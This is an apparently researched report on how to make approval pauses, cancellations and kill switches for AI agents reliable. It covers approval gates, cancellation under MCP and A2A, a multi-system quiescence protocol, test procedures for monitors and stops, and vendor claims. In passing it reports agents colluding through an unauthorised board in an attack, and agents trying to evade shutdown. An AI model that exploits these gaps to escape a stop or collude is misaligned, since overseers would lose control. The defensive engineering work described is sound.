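Khan argues that any framework with an approval pause has only three options. Khan makes two assumptions. First, several actions in the same step can run at once, and each takes effect independently. Second, a pause halts only its own branch, and the approval decision can't arrive until the framework returns control to the program that called it.

If nothing makes the email alongside the refund wait for the decision, it can go out during the pause, which Khan calls a leak. If the framework's own schedule makes it wait, the framework has serialised its actions and lost some of the speed of running them in parallel. If another component makes it wait, that component is admitting actions one by one, just before they take effect.

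The argument shows that a leak can occur in a run where nothing makes the email wait, which is enough to rule out a guarantee. Khan makes the slightly stronger claim that a leak occurs in every such run, but a slow email might happen to go out after the decision.

The first assumption fails if a framework runs only one action at a time. τ-bench's own agent does this by discarding every tool call in a turn except the first. The second fails if the framework checks every call in a turn before starting any, and pauses them all when one needs approval. Khan would count both designs as serialising. Serialising may add little delay. Three 2-second actions in one turn take 6 seconds in sequence instead of 2, and lookups can still run in parallel. The shop's 50 agents could also all keep working at the same time, since the rule applies only within each agent's turn.

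The argument also doesn't require the admitting component to be outside the framework, as Khan acknowledges. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime with a permission check in its own tool pipeline, though it claims no formal safety guarantee for it. Khan prefers an external gate because it can serve several frameworks at once and doesn't depend on each one releasing and keeping a fix.

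For a team that uses only one framework, serialising is probably the simplest way to make approvals reliable. It doesn't stop threads that keep running after a cancellation or time-out, and those threads are a better reason to build a gate.

### How the gate decides

Khan's gate, SoundGate, is a small program that runs separately from the agents. Before a tool acts, it has to send the gate the name of its run, a key that identifies the action (such as "refund for order 4017"), and whether the action needs approval. The gate then applies these rules in order:

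1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The first rule blocks actions from a thread that survives a cancellation, and the second blocks a node's repeated actions. In Khan's tests, the gate blocked every failure found in the six frameworks. When Khan sent the actions from the 1,200 live-model runs through the gate, none took effect during a pause.

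The gate doesn't detect that the framework has paused, however. It holds an action only if the tool marks that action as needing approval. In the live-model runs, the consequential action was marked at the gate, whereas in the unprotected program the pause was on a different branch. The fall from 215 cases to none therefore reflects both a better-placed check and an approval requirement on the right action. If the shop marks only refunds, SoundGate will release the email at once, just as the framework did. The shop has to mark the email as well, or send it only after the refund has gone through.

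If a tool generates a new key for each attempt, the gate can't detect a repeat, and a double payment may go unnoticed. If two different refunds for the same order share a key, the gate wrongly refuses the second, but that error is at least visible.

An action the gate has released may take effect later or not at all. Suppose the gate releases a refund at second 0, the operator cancels the run at second 2, and the payment provider accepts the transfer at second 20. Khan states that the gate can't call back an action it has released. It therefore enforces the fourth requirement only for actions it hasn't yet released. If a crash just after the release stops the refund from going out, the gate refuses the tool's retry as a duplicate. The shop should regularly compare the gate's list of released refunds with the payment provider's records.

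### Every action has to pass through the gate

A gate controls only the actions that reach it, so all of SoundGate's guarantees depend on every action passing through it, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. Connecting a Python framework takes a 22-line wrapper, but the shop also has to find and wrap every tool that can change something. Khan considers this search the real burden of the design. The shop could easily miss something. Llama called tools that didn't exist in 117 of 1,000 runs, and if a framework passes unknown calls to a general-purpose handler, that handler needs the wrapper too.

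The operating system can stop a tool from bypassing the gate even if a programmer forgets to add the wrapper. Khan used two features of Linux to stop a tool's process from connecting to anything except the gate. A tool without the wrapper then fails with an error the first time it tries to act, instead of acting unnoticed. Network rules don't cover files, shared memory or messages between programs on the same machine, so Khan added a filter on system calls. The filter blocked all three routes for a test tool that could otherwise use them.

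Under this arrangement, a process that can connect only to the gate can't reach the payment provider, even after the gate has released its refund. Khan's framework tests didn't have this problem because their actions were harmless entries in a local log. In the shop, a separate program on the gate's side would have to hold the payment credentials and send each released refund. This would make the system safer, since the agents would no longer have the credentials. The program could also check for a cancellation immediately before sending, which would shorten the time in which a released refund could still be sent after a stop.

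### What the proofs cover and what the gate costs

Khan used machine-checked proofs to show that a model of the gate's rules never releases a rejected action, an action from a cancelled run, or the same action twice, for any number of runs and actions. An exhaustive search of versions with up to four runs and three keys, about 75 million states, also found no violations. To connect the model to the real program, Khan ran the same 12 million random operations through both and got identical answers every time. This is strong evidence that the program follows the model, though Khan does not call it a proof.

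This work exposed two errors that ordinary tests had missed. In one, a tool could get a held action released by resubmitting it without the approval mark, and a later approval would release it again. In the other, a late rejection left an action on both the released and rejected lists. The proofs don't cover the wrappers, the network connection, what a tool does after the gate releases its action, or the replication software that lets a second copy of the gate take over when the first fails.

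The gate adds little delay. In 20 customer-service conversations from τ-bench, it added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write and at most 3.3, while a whole conversation took 30 to 40 seconds. Khan had the gate's test program approve every write immediately, so these figures exclude the time a person would need. If the gate saves each decision to disk before responding, so that a crash can't erase a cancellation, the typical delay rises to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds.

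The gate refused no legitimate write in this test. The agent did better without the gate in five of the 20 conversations and better with it in three. Khan attributes these differences to randomness in the models. That is plausible because every write went through, but 20 conversations are too few to show that the gate has no effect on success.

### Held actions can wait forever

All four of Khan's requirements are safety properties, so a gate that never released anything would satisfy them all. Khan leaves out the liveness requirement that someone eventually decides on each held action, because that depends on the people who approve actions and not on the gate. Frameworks set no time limit of their own either. LangGraph's pauses last until someone responds, and Temporal's documentation presents waiting "for hours, days or indefinitely" as an advantage, since a waiting agent uses no computing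 power.

If a refund waits forever for approval, the customer goes unpaid. An endless wait is more dangerous when the held action is protective, such as blocking a stolen card or withdrawing an agent's password, so the shop should let such actions through without approval. In SoundGate, the operator's cancel command needs no approval, but it still has to reach the gate, so it should have priority over the agents' requests.

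Khan suggests a watchdog, a separate program that rejects any held action after a set time. In a test with a half-second limit, the watchdog rejected the action as intended, and the gate refused a valid approval that came later. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a sample program, similarly stops waiting after five minutes unless the developer changes the limit. With a watchdog, the shop can promise an answer within a fixed time, as long as the watchdog runs. If it crashes, the action stays on hold, which is safe for a refund but means the shop misses its deadline.

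A time limit also protects the shop from late approvals. Other branches keep working while an action is on hold, and the facts behind it can change. If an operator approves a refund after three weeks, the customer may already have received a replacement. Once the limit has passed, the agent has to look up the order again and submit the refund as a new action with a new key.

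## Shut down delegated and queued work

A gate can refuse whatever an agent submits after a stop, but the agent may already have handed work to systems that can continue without the agent. Suppose agent A runs a returns campaign for the shop, and an operator kills its process at noon.

| What A has left behind | What can still happen after noon |
|---|---|
| A sub-agent at a delivery company | It keeps booking collections until it reaches the end of its list |
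| A message in a queue | A worker reads it at 12:05 and sends a refund |
| A scheduled job | It runs at midnight, and again every night after that |
| A credential that A derived from its own and gave to another program | The program may keep using it after the shop revokes A's |
| A $900 reservation at the payment provider | Another program turns it into a payment |

The scheduled job is especially easy to miss because an operator who looks for running processes at 12:01 won't see it. To stop this work, the shop has to reach other companies' systems, and often it can only ask those companies to cancel it.

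### What two common protocols promise

Agents can delegate work through two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to outside tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents give each other tasks. Both let the sender request cancellation, but neither guarantees that the work stops.

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), part of the 28 July revision, sets the rules for cancelling ordinary MCP requests. If the tool server runs as a local program, the client cancels by sending a notification with the request's ID. Over HTTP, the client closes the response stream, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation, even if a network fault caused it. The server "should" then stop, free its resources and send no response, but "should", unlike "must", permits exceptions in such standards. The server may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise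 the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it.

The client should ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled. But if a refund tool couldn't stop and returns a success response, that response may be the shop's only immediate evidence that the money has gone, so the shop should log late responses even if its agents ignore them. Over HTTP, the response can't arrive because the client has closed the stream that would have carried it.

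The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an extension for longer jobs in which the server returns a task ID and the client checks back for the result. MCP's *Tasks* requires the server to acknowledge a cancellation, but the server "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task's status may stay at "working" after the acknowledgement and later change to "completed". The Agentic AI Foundation describes cancellation under the July revision as "non-blocking and non-guaranteed".

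The extension also lets a client delete all its records of a task as soon as it sends the cancellation. The shop should instead store the task IDs somewhere they will remain after the agent stops, and keep checking on the tasks. Even a status of "failed" doesn't prove that the work has stopped, because the server may give that status to any task that has exceeded its time limit.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) says that the A2A protocol guarantees an attempt to cancel a task. Companies that implement the protocol describe the result differently. Google Cloud's *Method*, a developer reference page, says the sender should expect "no more task updates" if the agent supports cancellation, which leaves open whether the work continues unreported. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task* says that a "canceled" status acknowledges the sender's intent and doesn't prove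 that an active worker has stopped. If the task has already ended, Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* returns the task's final state unchanged, whereas software described in Oracle's *A2A Protocol* raises an error, which an operator could easily mistake for a failed stop.

The sender may also not know what the remote agent has started. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work. If the delivery company's agent has passed half its list to a subcontractor, the shop may never learn that the subcontractor exists.

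Cooperative cancellation, which lets the provider decide whether to stop, is still a reasonable rule for remote work. A payment provider that dropped every transfer as soon as a customer cancelled might debit the shop without crediting the buyer. The provider knows which steps it can safely abandon, and the shop usually doesn't. The request may also arrive after the work has finished. Because the provider may keep working or may already have finished, its acknowledgement shows only that it received the request.

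A protocol can at least require a clear refusal. A task system from the defence company Anduril immediately cancels a task on request if the task has not yet gone to an agent. Once an agent has the task, the agent decides whether to cancel it, and if it can't, it must return an error that explains why. The shop would then know which task it had to stop some other way.

### A stop that looks complete

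Zhu and Wang give a counterexample in which every sign suggests that an agent has stopped, yet one of its actions still takes effect. In the shop, it could happen like this:

1. Agent A reserves $900 at the payment provider for a customer's refund.
2. A puts a message in the delivery company's queue, asking a worker there to release the money once the parcel arrives.
3. The operator cancels A's task, and the service that runs it confirms the cancellation.
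4. The shop revokes A's access token.
5. A's process exits.
6. The parcel arrives, and the worker turns the reservation into a payment.

The confirmation, the revocation and the exit are all genuine, but the queue had accepted the message before any of them, and the payment provider checked A's token only when it made the reservation. Expiring credentials would leave the same gap unless the provider checked them again at the commit point.

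The shop could ask the delivery company to shut down the worker, but that would also halt its legitimate work sending out replacement parcels for another department. If the worker were left running, it would go on acting for the returns campaign. The shop therefore needs to know which authority each of the worker's tasks relies on.

### Two empty queues and a missing message

Checking every queue is not enough either. Suppose refunds pass from an approvals queue to a payments queue, and only one is left.

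| Time | Event | Approvals queue | Payments queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The refund is waiting for approval | 1 | 0 |
| 12:00:01 | A worker approves it and sends it on | 0 | 0 |
| 12:00:02 | An auditor checks both queues | 0 | 0 |
| 12:00:03 | The refund reaches the payments queue | 0 | 1 |
| 12:00:04 | Another worker pays it | 0 | 0 |

At 12:00:02, both queues are empty while the refund is travelling between them. The auditor misses it despite checking both queues at the same instant, which is difficult to do across two companies.

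Computer scientists call this problem distributed termination detection. In 1980 Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a solution for work that spreads from one process. Each process must acknowledge every message it receives. When a message wakes an idle process, that process delays its acknowledgement until it is idle again and has received acknowledgements for everything it sent. It acknowledges all other messages immediately. When the process that began the work is idle and has all its acknowledgements, nothing is running and no message is in transit. At 12:00:02, the approvals worker would still be missing an acknowledgement, so it couldn't report that it had finished.

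Friedemann Mattern later developed message-counting algorithms that work even if messages arrive out of order. In the example, the auditor would find one message sent and none received. But a single count can mislead because the auditor reads different counters at different times. A message counted on arrival but not on departure can offset another that has been sent but has not arrived. In one of Mattern's methods, the auditor counts sent and received messages twice and concludes that the work is over only if all four totals are equal.

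Ending an agent's authority is different from ending all activity. The delivery company's worker can stay busy with replacement parcels long after the returns campaign has lost all authority. Every process may also be idle at noon while the midnight job is still waiting to start. The classical algorithms also rely on each process to count and acknowledge correctly, and the shop can't assume that an agent it is trying to stop will do so.

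### Ending one authority across several systems

Zhu and Wang's protocol aims for what they call quiescence, a state in which no remaining task, message or credential can cause a further effect under the stopped authority. Each authority has a version number, or epoch. If the returns campaign is at epoch 7, the shop would stop it as follows:

1. Retire the authority. A central ledger marks epoch 7 as retired and from then on refuses to issue, extend or pass on any permission under it. In the same indivisible step, the ledger freezes a list of every system the campaign can reach and every message already sent under epoch 7.
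2. Fence each receiving system. A fence is a rule that makes the system refuse actions authorised before a given stop. The payment provider enters the fence in the same log as its payments. It refuses every epoch 7 payment that comes after that entry, and issues a receipt for each outstanding one it accepted before.
3. Account for messages in transit. For every message on the frozen list, there must be a record that a named task accepted it, a fence refused it or an enforced deadline expired.
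4. Combine the certificates. Each system signs a statement of what it has closed and what remains open. A verifier checks that all the statements concern the same stop, that no system is missing and that every message is accounted for.

Retiring the authority doesn't stop a program that already holds epoch 7 permission from using it at any provider that has not yet installed its fence. In the counterexample, the payment provider's fence would stop the $900 payment if it was in place before the parcel arrived. If the payment came first, the money would be gone, but the shop would have a receipt for it.

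Each provider compares the fence only with entries in its own log, so the companies' clocks don't have to agree. The verifier matches individual messages instead of just comparing totals. If the shop sent messages 1 to 5 and the records show arrivals of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, both totals are five even though message 5 is missing.

For a shared worker, the protocol records which authority each task is using and which others would be sufficient. If either the returns campaign or the deliveries department may authorise a collection, one booked under the campaign can continue after the campaign is retired. To allow this, the system must check the department's authority afresh and switch the task to it in one indivisible step, without changing what the task does. Just relabelling the task isn't enough. A collection that needs both authorities has to end when either is retired.

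### Why a time-out never counts as success

The verifier returns one of three verdicts:

- *Quiescent* means that every system on the list has a fence, every affected task is closed or has moved to another authority, and every message is accounted for.
- *Not quiescent* means that there is evidence of something still open, such as a live task or a payment accepted after the fence.
- *Indeterminate* means that evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

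Known trouble takes precedence over missing evidence. If one provider is silent and another reports a live task, the verdict is "not quiescent".

As with an unconfirmed stop command, the shop can't tell from silence whether a provider has stopped, so no amount of waiting justifies the verdict "quiescent". Under a lease, a receiving system can safely refuse to act when it hears nothing, but the shop can't safely announce on the same evidence that others have stopped.

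Zhu and Wang prove that the verifier never issues a false certificate, as long as nine assumptions hold. This is a safety property and needs no fairness assumption. To guarantee that the certificate eventually arrives, a liveness property, they also assume that every system eventually supplies its evidence and that every fence or clean-up step that remains possible eventually happens. The shop can't enforce either assumption at companies it doesn't control, so it should set its own time limit, such as ten minutes, after which someone telephones the provider or freezes the account. The verdict stays "indeterminate" until the evidence arrives.

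Some providers can't supply the evidence because they offer no fence, no enforced expiry and no reliable way to look up outstanding work. The shop will never get a certificate that covers them. It is better to learn this before delegating work to them than during an emergency.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the frozen list is complete. If a system is missing from the list, it supplies no evidence, and the verifier has no record that any is due. OpenAI had this problem in July, when it overlooked a version of its research model that was still in use.

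### How far the tests go

Zhu and Wang tested a working version of the protocol on 17 cases, and all 17 produced the results they had specified in advance. The central cases used the same worker program, which scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway.

| What the controller did | Late actions that took effect |
|---|---|
| Cancelled only | 2 of 2 |
| Cancelled and retired the authority, without a fence | 1 of 1 |
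| Cancelled, retired the authority and installed a fence | 0 of 2 |
| The same, with a restart or an out-of-date process | 0 of 2 |

The worker had always scheduled its action before the controller intervened, so the difference comes from the fence rather than the timing of the cancellation. The results don't measure how often real services act after acknowledging a cancellation, because the researchers programmed the worker to do so.

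A separate checking program agreed with all 17 results. The researchers then altered recorded runs in 44 ways, for example by showing a message as sent after the stop, and recalculated the digital fingerprints so the records looked unaltered. The checker rejected all 44.

The test was small, and its designers wrote the protocol, the cases, the expected results, the checker and the alterations, so a mistake in their understanding of the problem could affect all five. Everything ran locally without outside services, using a ledger stored in a file and harmless records in place of payments. Labels such as "MCP" and "A2A" stood for types of system. The results are good evidence that the program follows its own rules, but no evidence that payment or delivery companies would install the fences, which is the harder part of putting the protocol into practice.

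### Hand-off and compensation

Even a successful stop can leave work half done. Suppose A has reserved the $900, emailed the customer and booked a van when the fence stops it. The money stays reserved, the customer expects a refund and the van is on its way. The shop can let another agent finish the job (a hand-off) or undo the completed steps (compensation).

Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), a draft specification from May, provides for both. Its kill switch should try to hand an agent's unfinished steps to a registered substitute before ending the agent. If the hand-off fails, it marks those steps for compensation. The specification also has a general rule that if a step in a multi-step task still fails after its retries, the software undoes the completed steps in reverse order. This order matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. In the shop, the software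 would cancel the van, send the customer a correction and release the $900.

Compensation works only if someone has planned for it. Microsoft's design requires each action to have a description that includes whether it is fully, partly or not at all reversible, the command that undoes it, if there is one, and how long that command remains usable, up to a day. Irreversible actions require a more trusted agent. The email to the customer is at best partly reversible, because a correction doesn't make her forget the first message.

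Handing off first also has risks. If the operator is stopping A because its refunds are wrong, a substitute that inherits them may complete them. The kill-switch rules also set a time limit for the routine that terminates the agent, five seconds by default, but none for the preceding hand-off, so a hand-off that hangs could delay the kill indefinitely. In an emergency stop, the shop should block A's actions first and then decide which steps should continue.

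Under Microsoft's draft, if the termination routine is missing, crashes or times out, the result must record that the agent was not terminated. But the software must then remove the agent and its substitute from the kill switch's register, whether or not the kill succeeded. Read literally, this means an operator whose first attempt timed out may have to register the agent again before a second attempt can work. The substitute would also be off the register, even though it may have just taken over the work.

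Compensation also needs permission to act. Cancelling a van and releasing a reservation are external actions, so a fence that blocks everything under epoch 7 may block them too. Zhu and Wang treat compensation as separate work with its own authorisation. The shop could prepare this authorisation in advance, limit it to the undo commands, and give it to a program that A can't control.

### Cutting links as well as processes

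The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents in August 2026, after several incidents in which agents did things their operators had not intended. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. The agency adds that ending the agent's process may not be enough, and that organisations may also need controls that quickly restrict network access and disconnect agents from the systems that run their models.

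Neither cut affects work that A has already handed over, such as the message in the delivery company's queue. Cutting the network can even make that message harder to stop if only A's machine can cancel it. The shop should therefore send cancellations and fences from a separate machine, which also holds the list of everything A has delegated.

Other parts of the advice would reduce the work an agent can leave behind. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, which would help the shop pick out A's jobs in a provider's records. It also recommends credentials with the shortest workable lifetime, and proxies that add a credential to a request without showing it to the agent, so the agent can't pass it on. At the strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction, the agent has no outside connection and uses a locally hosted model, so it can't delegate work to another company.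 Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency also advises keeping agents, their supporting infrastructure and their models separate where possible, which would make it easier to cut one off without disabling the rest.

The advice is general and sets no time limits, and the NCSC plans to replace it with formal guidance. It also has little on what to do after a shutdown. An opinion piece in Gulf News suggests that staff check for unfinished transactions and active scheduled work before they restart anything. If A's midnight job is on the shop's own server and the operator restores the network at 11 pm without removing the job, the refunds start again at midnight, even though nobody has restarted A.

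## Test the guarantee and judge the evidence

An auditor who asks whether the shop's monitor and stop command work may receive a proof, test results or a record of past stops. A proof covers every run of a model of the system, as long as its assumptions hold, but the real system may differ from that model. Tests use the real system but cover only the runs the tester produced. A record of past stops comes almost entirely from ordinary load. If the shop's operators stopped the agents 30 times last year, but never while the model queue was full, the record doesn't show whether a stop would work during an overload.

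A proof is most useful to a tester as a list of assumptions to test. If it assumes that every process eventually releases the database lock, the tester should hold the lock and see what happens. If it assumes that every message arrives, the tester should drop some messages.

### A proof of the wrong requirement

A correct proof can also establish the wrong thing, as happened with the robot supervisors in *Realizability Is Not Enough*. The software that generates these supervisors first checks whether the specification is realizable, meaning that some supervisor can satisfy it whatever the environment does within the stated assumptions.

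In one of the test domains, a simulated robot has to carry butter and bread from a kitchen to a dining table. Any move may fail, and the supervisor must log each failure before it tries again. The researchers wanted to assume that repeated attempts eventually succeed. One formula for this was

GF(attempted → succeeds at the next step)

An "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The robot attempts no move while the supervisor logs a failure, so every logging step satisfies the formula. The environment could therefore make every move fail without breaking the assumption, and no supervisor could guarantee the delivery. The software found the specification unrealizable in all 44 trials, which covered two ways of encoding the actions and 22 orderings of the variables.

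The natural repair is a flag that stays set from the first attempt until the action succeeds:

GF(pending → succeeds at the next step)

With this change, the specification was realizable in all 44 trials. But all 44 supervisors contained a trap, a group of states from which the robot could never finish the delivery. In one trap, the supervisor kept trying to put an item down and never moved the robot again. An earlier move stayed pending forever, which made the assumption false, so the specification no longer required the supervisor to deliver anything.

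The time and memory used to generate the faulty supervisors were only a weak sign of the fault. The main data structure's peak size was within 6% of its size for a sound specification, and the computation took 1.4 to 2 times as long. The researchers also added a rule that the supervisor must keep retrying pending actions, but this changed nothing in the two domains where they tested it, because the false assumption exempted the supervisor from that rule too.

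A separate auditing program found the traps by searching each generated supervisor for states with no route to the goal. As with other reachability checks, passing doesn't guarantee that a supervisor will reach the goal. The researchers' recommended formulation also doesn't require the supervisor to reach the goal if actions keep failing forever. None of the proofs cover the robot's timing, communication software or physical movements. The team checked those separately by forcing failures in simulation and flying a drone.

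For each assumption in a proof, the auditor should ask whether the monitor, the scheduler or an agent could make it false, and what the system would still have to do if one did.

### A test procedure

Suppose the shop promises that the monitor checks every write within 3.7 seconds, that a stop command ends all writes within 15 seconds, and that an expired lease ends them within 30.3 seconds of the last renewal if the command never arrives. A tester could examine these promises in the following order, on a copy of the system with test accounts:

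1. List everything the monitor and the stop command wait for, and compare the list with a trace of the files, locks and network connections they actually use. The shop fails if the trace shows something missing from the list, or if nobody can say who else uses an item and what decides who goes next.
2. Fill each shared resource with agent requests, first one at a time and then all together. This includes model slots, rate limits, token budgets, processors, memory and message queues. The shop fails if any write waits more than 3.7 seconds for its check, or if the wait is still growing when the test ends.
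3. Take the database lock and keep it. Then repeat the test with a program that crashes while it holds the lock. The shop fails if the monitor or the stop misses its deadline, or if the lock stays taken until a person intervenes.
4. Delay every stop command by a minute, then drop them all, then drop only the confirmations. The shop fails if an agent's action takes effect after the lease should have expired, or if the dashboard reports a stop that nothing has confirmed.
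5. Kill the monitor. In a second trial, suspend it so that its connections stay open. In a third, block only the thread that does the checking, so that heartbeats continue. The shop fails if the agents receive a new lease without a completed check, or if they can act after the old one runs out.
6. Issue a stop while several agents are working on one task, with a refund on its way to the payment provider, a message in another company's queue and a job scheduled for midnight. The shop fails if any agent, subagent or job starts new work under the stopped authority after the 15 seconds.
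7. Look for late effects in the records of the payment provider, the mail server and the database. The shop fails if a single effect is later than the promised limit. If a record is missing, the result is undecided and doesn't count as a pass.

The load in step 2 has to last long enough for the queue to build up. With the three agent streams that overload the shop's GPU, a first-come-first-served queue grows by 0.2 seconds of work every second. A 10-second test would add only 2 seconds to the monitor's wait, while a 10-minute test would add 2 minutes.

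In step 6, timing matters more than duration. Suppose a refund takes 20 seconds and the stop fails only if it arrives in the 10 milliseconds between the gate's last check and the payment. A stop at a random moment has a 1 in 2,000 chance of exposing the fault, and 300 random stops would miss it about 86% of the time. The tester should also suspend the program between the check and the payment, issue the stop, and then let the program continue.

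In step 7, the tester shouldn't rely on the agents' dashboard, because it may show only that the command was sent. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece on defence, describes a hypothetical logistics system whose main interface acknowledges a stop command while a delegated agent keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service. It recommends using records from the systems that grant permissions, carry out actions and register their effects, and protecting those records from changes by the AI. The tester must also keep searching until after the next scheduled job.

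Before trusting a clean result, the tester should confirm that the test can fail. One way is to plant a late refund and see whether anyone finds it. Another is to take away the monitor's priority and repeat step 2. If the test still passes without that priority, the load was probably too light.

The shop should repeat the procedure when something relevant changes. Eurasia Review lists a new model, an added tool, a wider permission and a change in delegation. The shop should also repeat it when recovering from an incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents to verify containment before they resume. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, this includes checking that monitors, logs, network restrictions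 and shutdown mechanisms work before agents restart. The agencies also advise operators to attack their own monitors in tests and to have a shutdown policy for monitor outages.

### What 300 successful stops show

Suppose the tester issues 300 stops and finds no late effect. If each stop fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. At p = 1%, the chance is about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but can't rule out a rate just under that. In general, the limit comes from solving

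(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For n of about 30 or more, the answer is close to 3/n.

| Stops without a late effect | Highest failure rate the result leaves open, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to most success stories. Eurasia Review reports that the UK AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during an evaluation in July, then terminated the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. This shows that the institute could stop those runs on that day, but it is a sample of one.

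The limit also applies only to the loads tested. If 280 of the 300 stops took place under normal load and 20 with the model queue full, the failure rate with a full queue could still be as high as 14%. A combined figure of "below 1%" would hide this.

The stops also need to be independent. Suppose the tester runs them in ten batches of 30 and restarts the system only between batches. If some condition set at startup, such as the order in which processes joined a queue, determines whether a whole batch succeeds, the tester has made only ten independent trials, and the limit is 26%.

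A single late effect among the 300 would raise the limit only to about 1.6%, but it would refute a guarantee. If the shop then fixes the fault, the earlier successes came from a different system, so the count should start again. A failure rate also doesn't describe what happens when an agent influences the load. A fault that appears once in 1,000 stops under random conditions may appear every time a particular agent gets into a loop.

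### Slow stops behind a good average

Suppose 297 of the 300 stops take 3 seconds each and the other three take 10 minutes each. The average is about 9 seconds, within the shop's 15-second limit, and the median is 3 seconds. But at 100 writes a second, each 10-minute stop lets through 60,000 writes, while the 297 3-second stops let through 89,100 in total, or 300 each.

The average looks even better if the three slow stops never finish, because software that averages only completed stops will leave them out and report 3 seconds. The tester should count every unfinished stop as a failure.

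A test program can also miss slow cases if it waits for each stop to finish before issuing the next. Suppose it is scheduled to issue one stop a minute, and the queue freezes for 10 minutes. If it waits, it records one slow stop. If it had kept to its schedule, it would have recorded about ten. Test stops should therefore go out at fixed or random times, whether or not earlier ones have finished.

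The shop should report the longest time a stop took under each load, the number of stops that missed the deadline and the number that never finished. The upper limit has to come from the response-time calculation, because a later stop could take longer than any in the test. If a measured time exceeds the calculated limit, one of the numbers in the calculation is wrong.

### Stand-down drills

In late 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed a regular form for such tests, the stand-down drill. An organisation tells its agents to stand down, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer access its systems. The article addresses any organisation that plans to use agents, especially defence buyers and operators of critical infrastructure, and argues that these organisations should give agents no system access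 until they are sure of the result.

The article's main reason is that an agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Telling the model to stop achieves little if the harness still lets it use the tools. The article adds that buyers can ask whether today's agents stop under pressure without first settling the debate about long-term risks from AI.

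It also states that agents must be drilled as a team, and cites an investigation by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, into the Hugging Face incident. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. A drill on one isolated agent would not show whether another agent takes over its work after it is stopped.

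The two parts of the drill catch different faults. An agent with no access may still have a refund waiting in another company's queue, and an idle agent may still have a password it can use later. An organisation can pass the drill when load is light and nothing else is failing, so a pass is weak evidence unless the drill includes the loads and faults of the test procedure and the staff on duty don't know when it will happen.

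Eurasia Review similarly demands that defence contractors show what happens when an operator withdraws permission halfway through a task, whether dependent processes also stop, and how long this takes across the whole deployment. It also calls for operators to practise working without the AI. Otherwise they may hesitate to shut the agents down because too much depends on them.

Like Zhu and Wang's verifier, the piece treats missing evidence as neither success nor failure. It adds that the organisation should then reduce the system's permissions until it can show they are justified, rather than keep the system running because nobody can prove anything is wrong.

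### What vendors claim and publish

Several companies now sell emergency stops for AI agents. The security company CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026 and promised that a defender could terminate a rogue agent "where it runs". CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said companies building agents "never had the off button, and now they do", according to *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* in The Indian Express.

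Further down in the launch announcement, CrowdStrike says more cautiously that the product stops agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The gateway is a central point that inspects traffic between agents and AI models, and the endpoint is the computer on which the agent runs. In a companion release, CrowdStrike (2026) promises termination "in real time" but also criticises rival products that work only on the network, because the agent executes on the endpoint and may use a local model whose traffic never crosses the network. Based on the company's own description, that criticism seems to apply to the first version of its kill switch. In an announcement with the chipmaker NVIDIA, CrowdStrike (2026) extends the switch to OpenShell, a secure environment for running agents, but describes some of the integration as planned.

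The launch announcement gives no stopping time, load or test results. This leaves a buyer with nothing to check, though it doesn't show that the product is slow or unreliable. A test could at least refute OpenAI's 35-second figure for Control Room.

Other vendors rely on withdrawing an agent's access. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an Agent Kill Switch that blocks an agent's credentials, and the company says the order "holds, even if the agent tries to evade it", according to Axios. JetStream Security's product revokes one agent's permissions and leaves the others running. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* presents the product's activity record as proof for auditors that a person can halt an AI system on demand. A record of who triggered the shutdown and when is useful, but it doesn't show that the payment provider received nothing afterwards.

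Revoking access may also be harder than these descriptions suggest. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the report from a May 2026 NIST workshop lists credential revocation among the areas that need more work, and warns that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can use several connected services.

A buyer can learn more from a product's detailed instructions than from its launch announcement. ServiceNow, whose software runs business workflows, describes three controls: one for plans that agents are already carrying out, one that deactivates the trigger that starts an agent, and a status switch that prevents new executions. An administrator who uses only the status switch may leave current work running, so a buyer should ask which of these steps a single "kill" button performs. Some products also differ in who or what triggers the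 stop. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* mentions a kill switch from Trust3 AI that can act automatically when an agent's security score falls too low. This removes the wait for a person but makes the stop depend on the score being up to date.

### Prevention and narrow permissions

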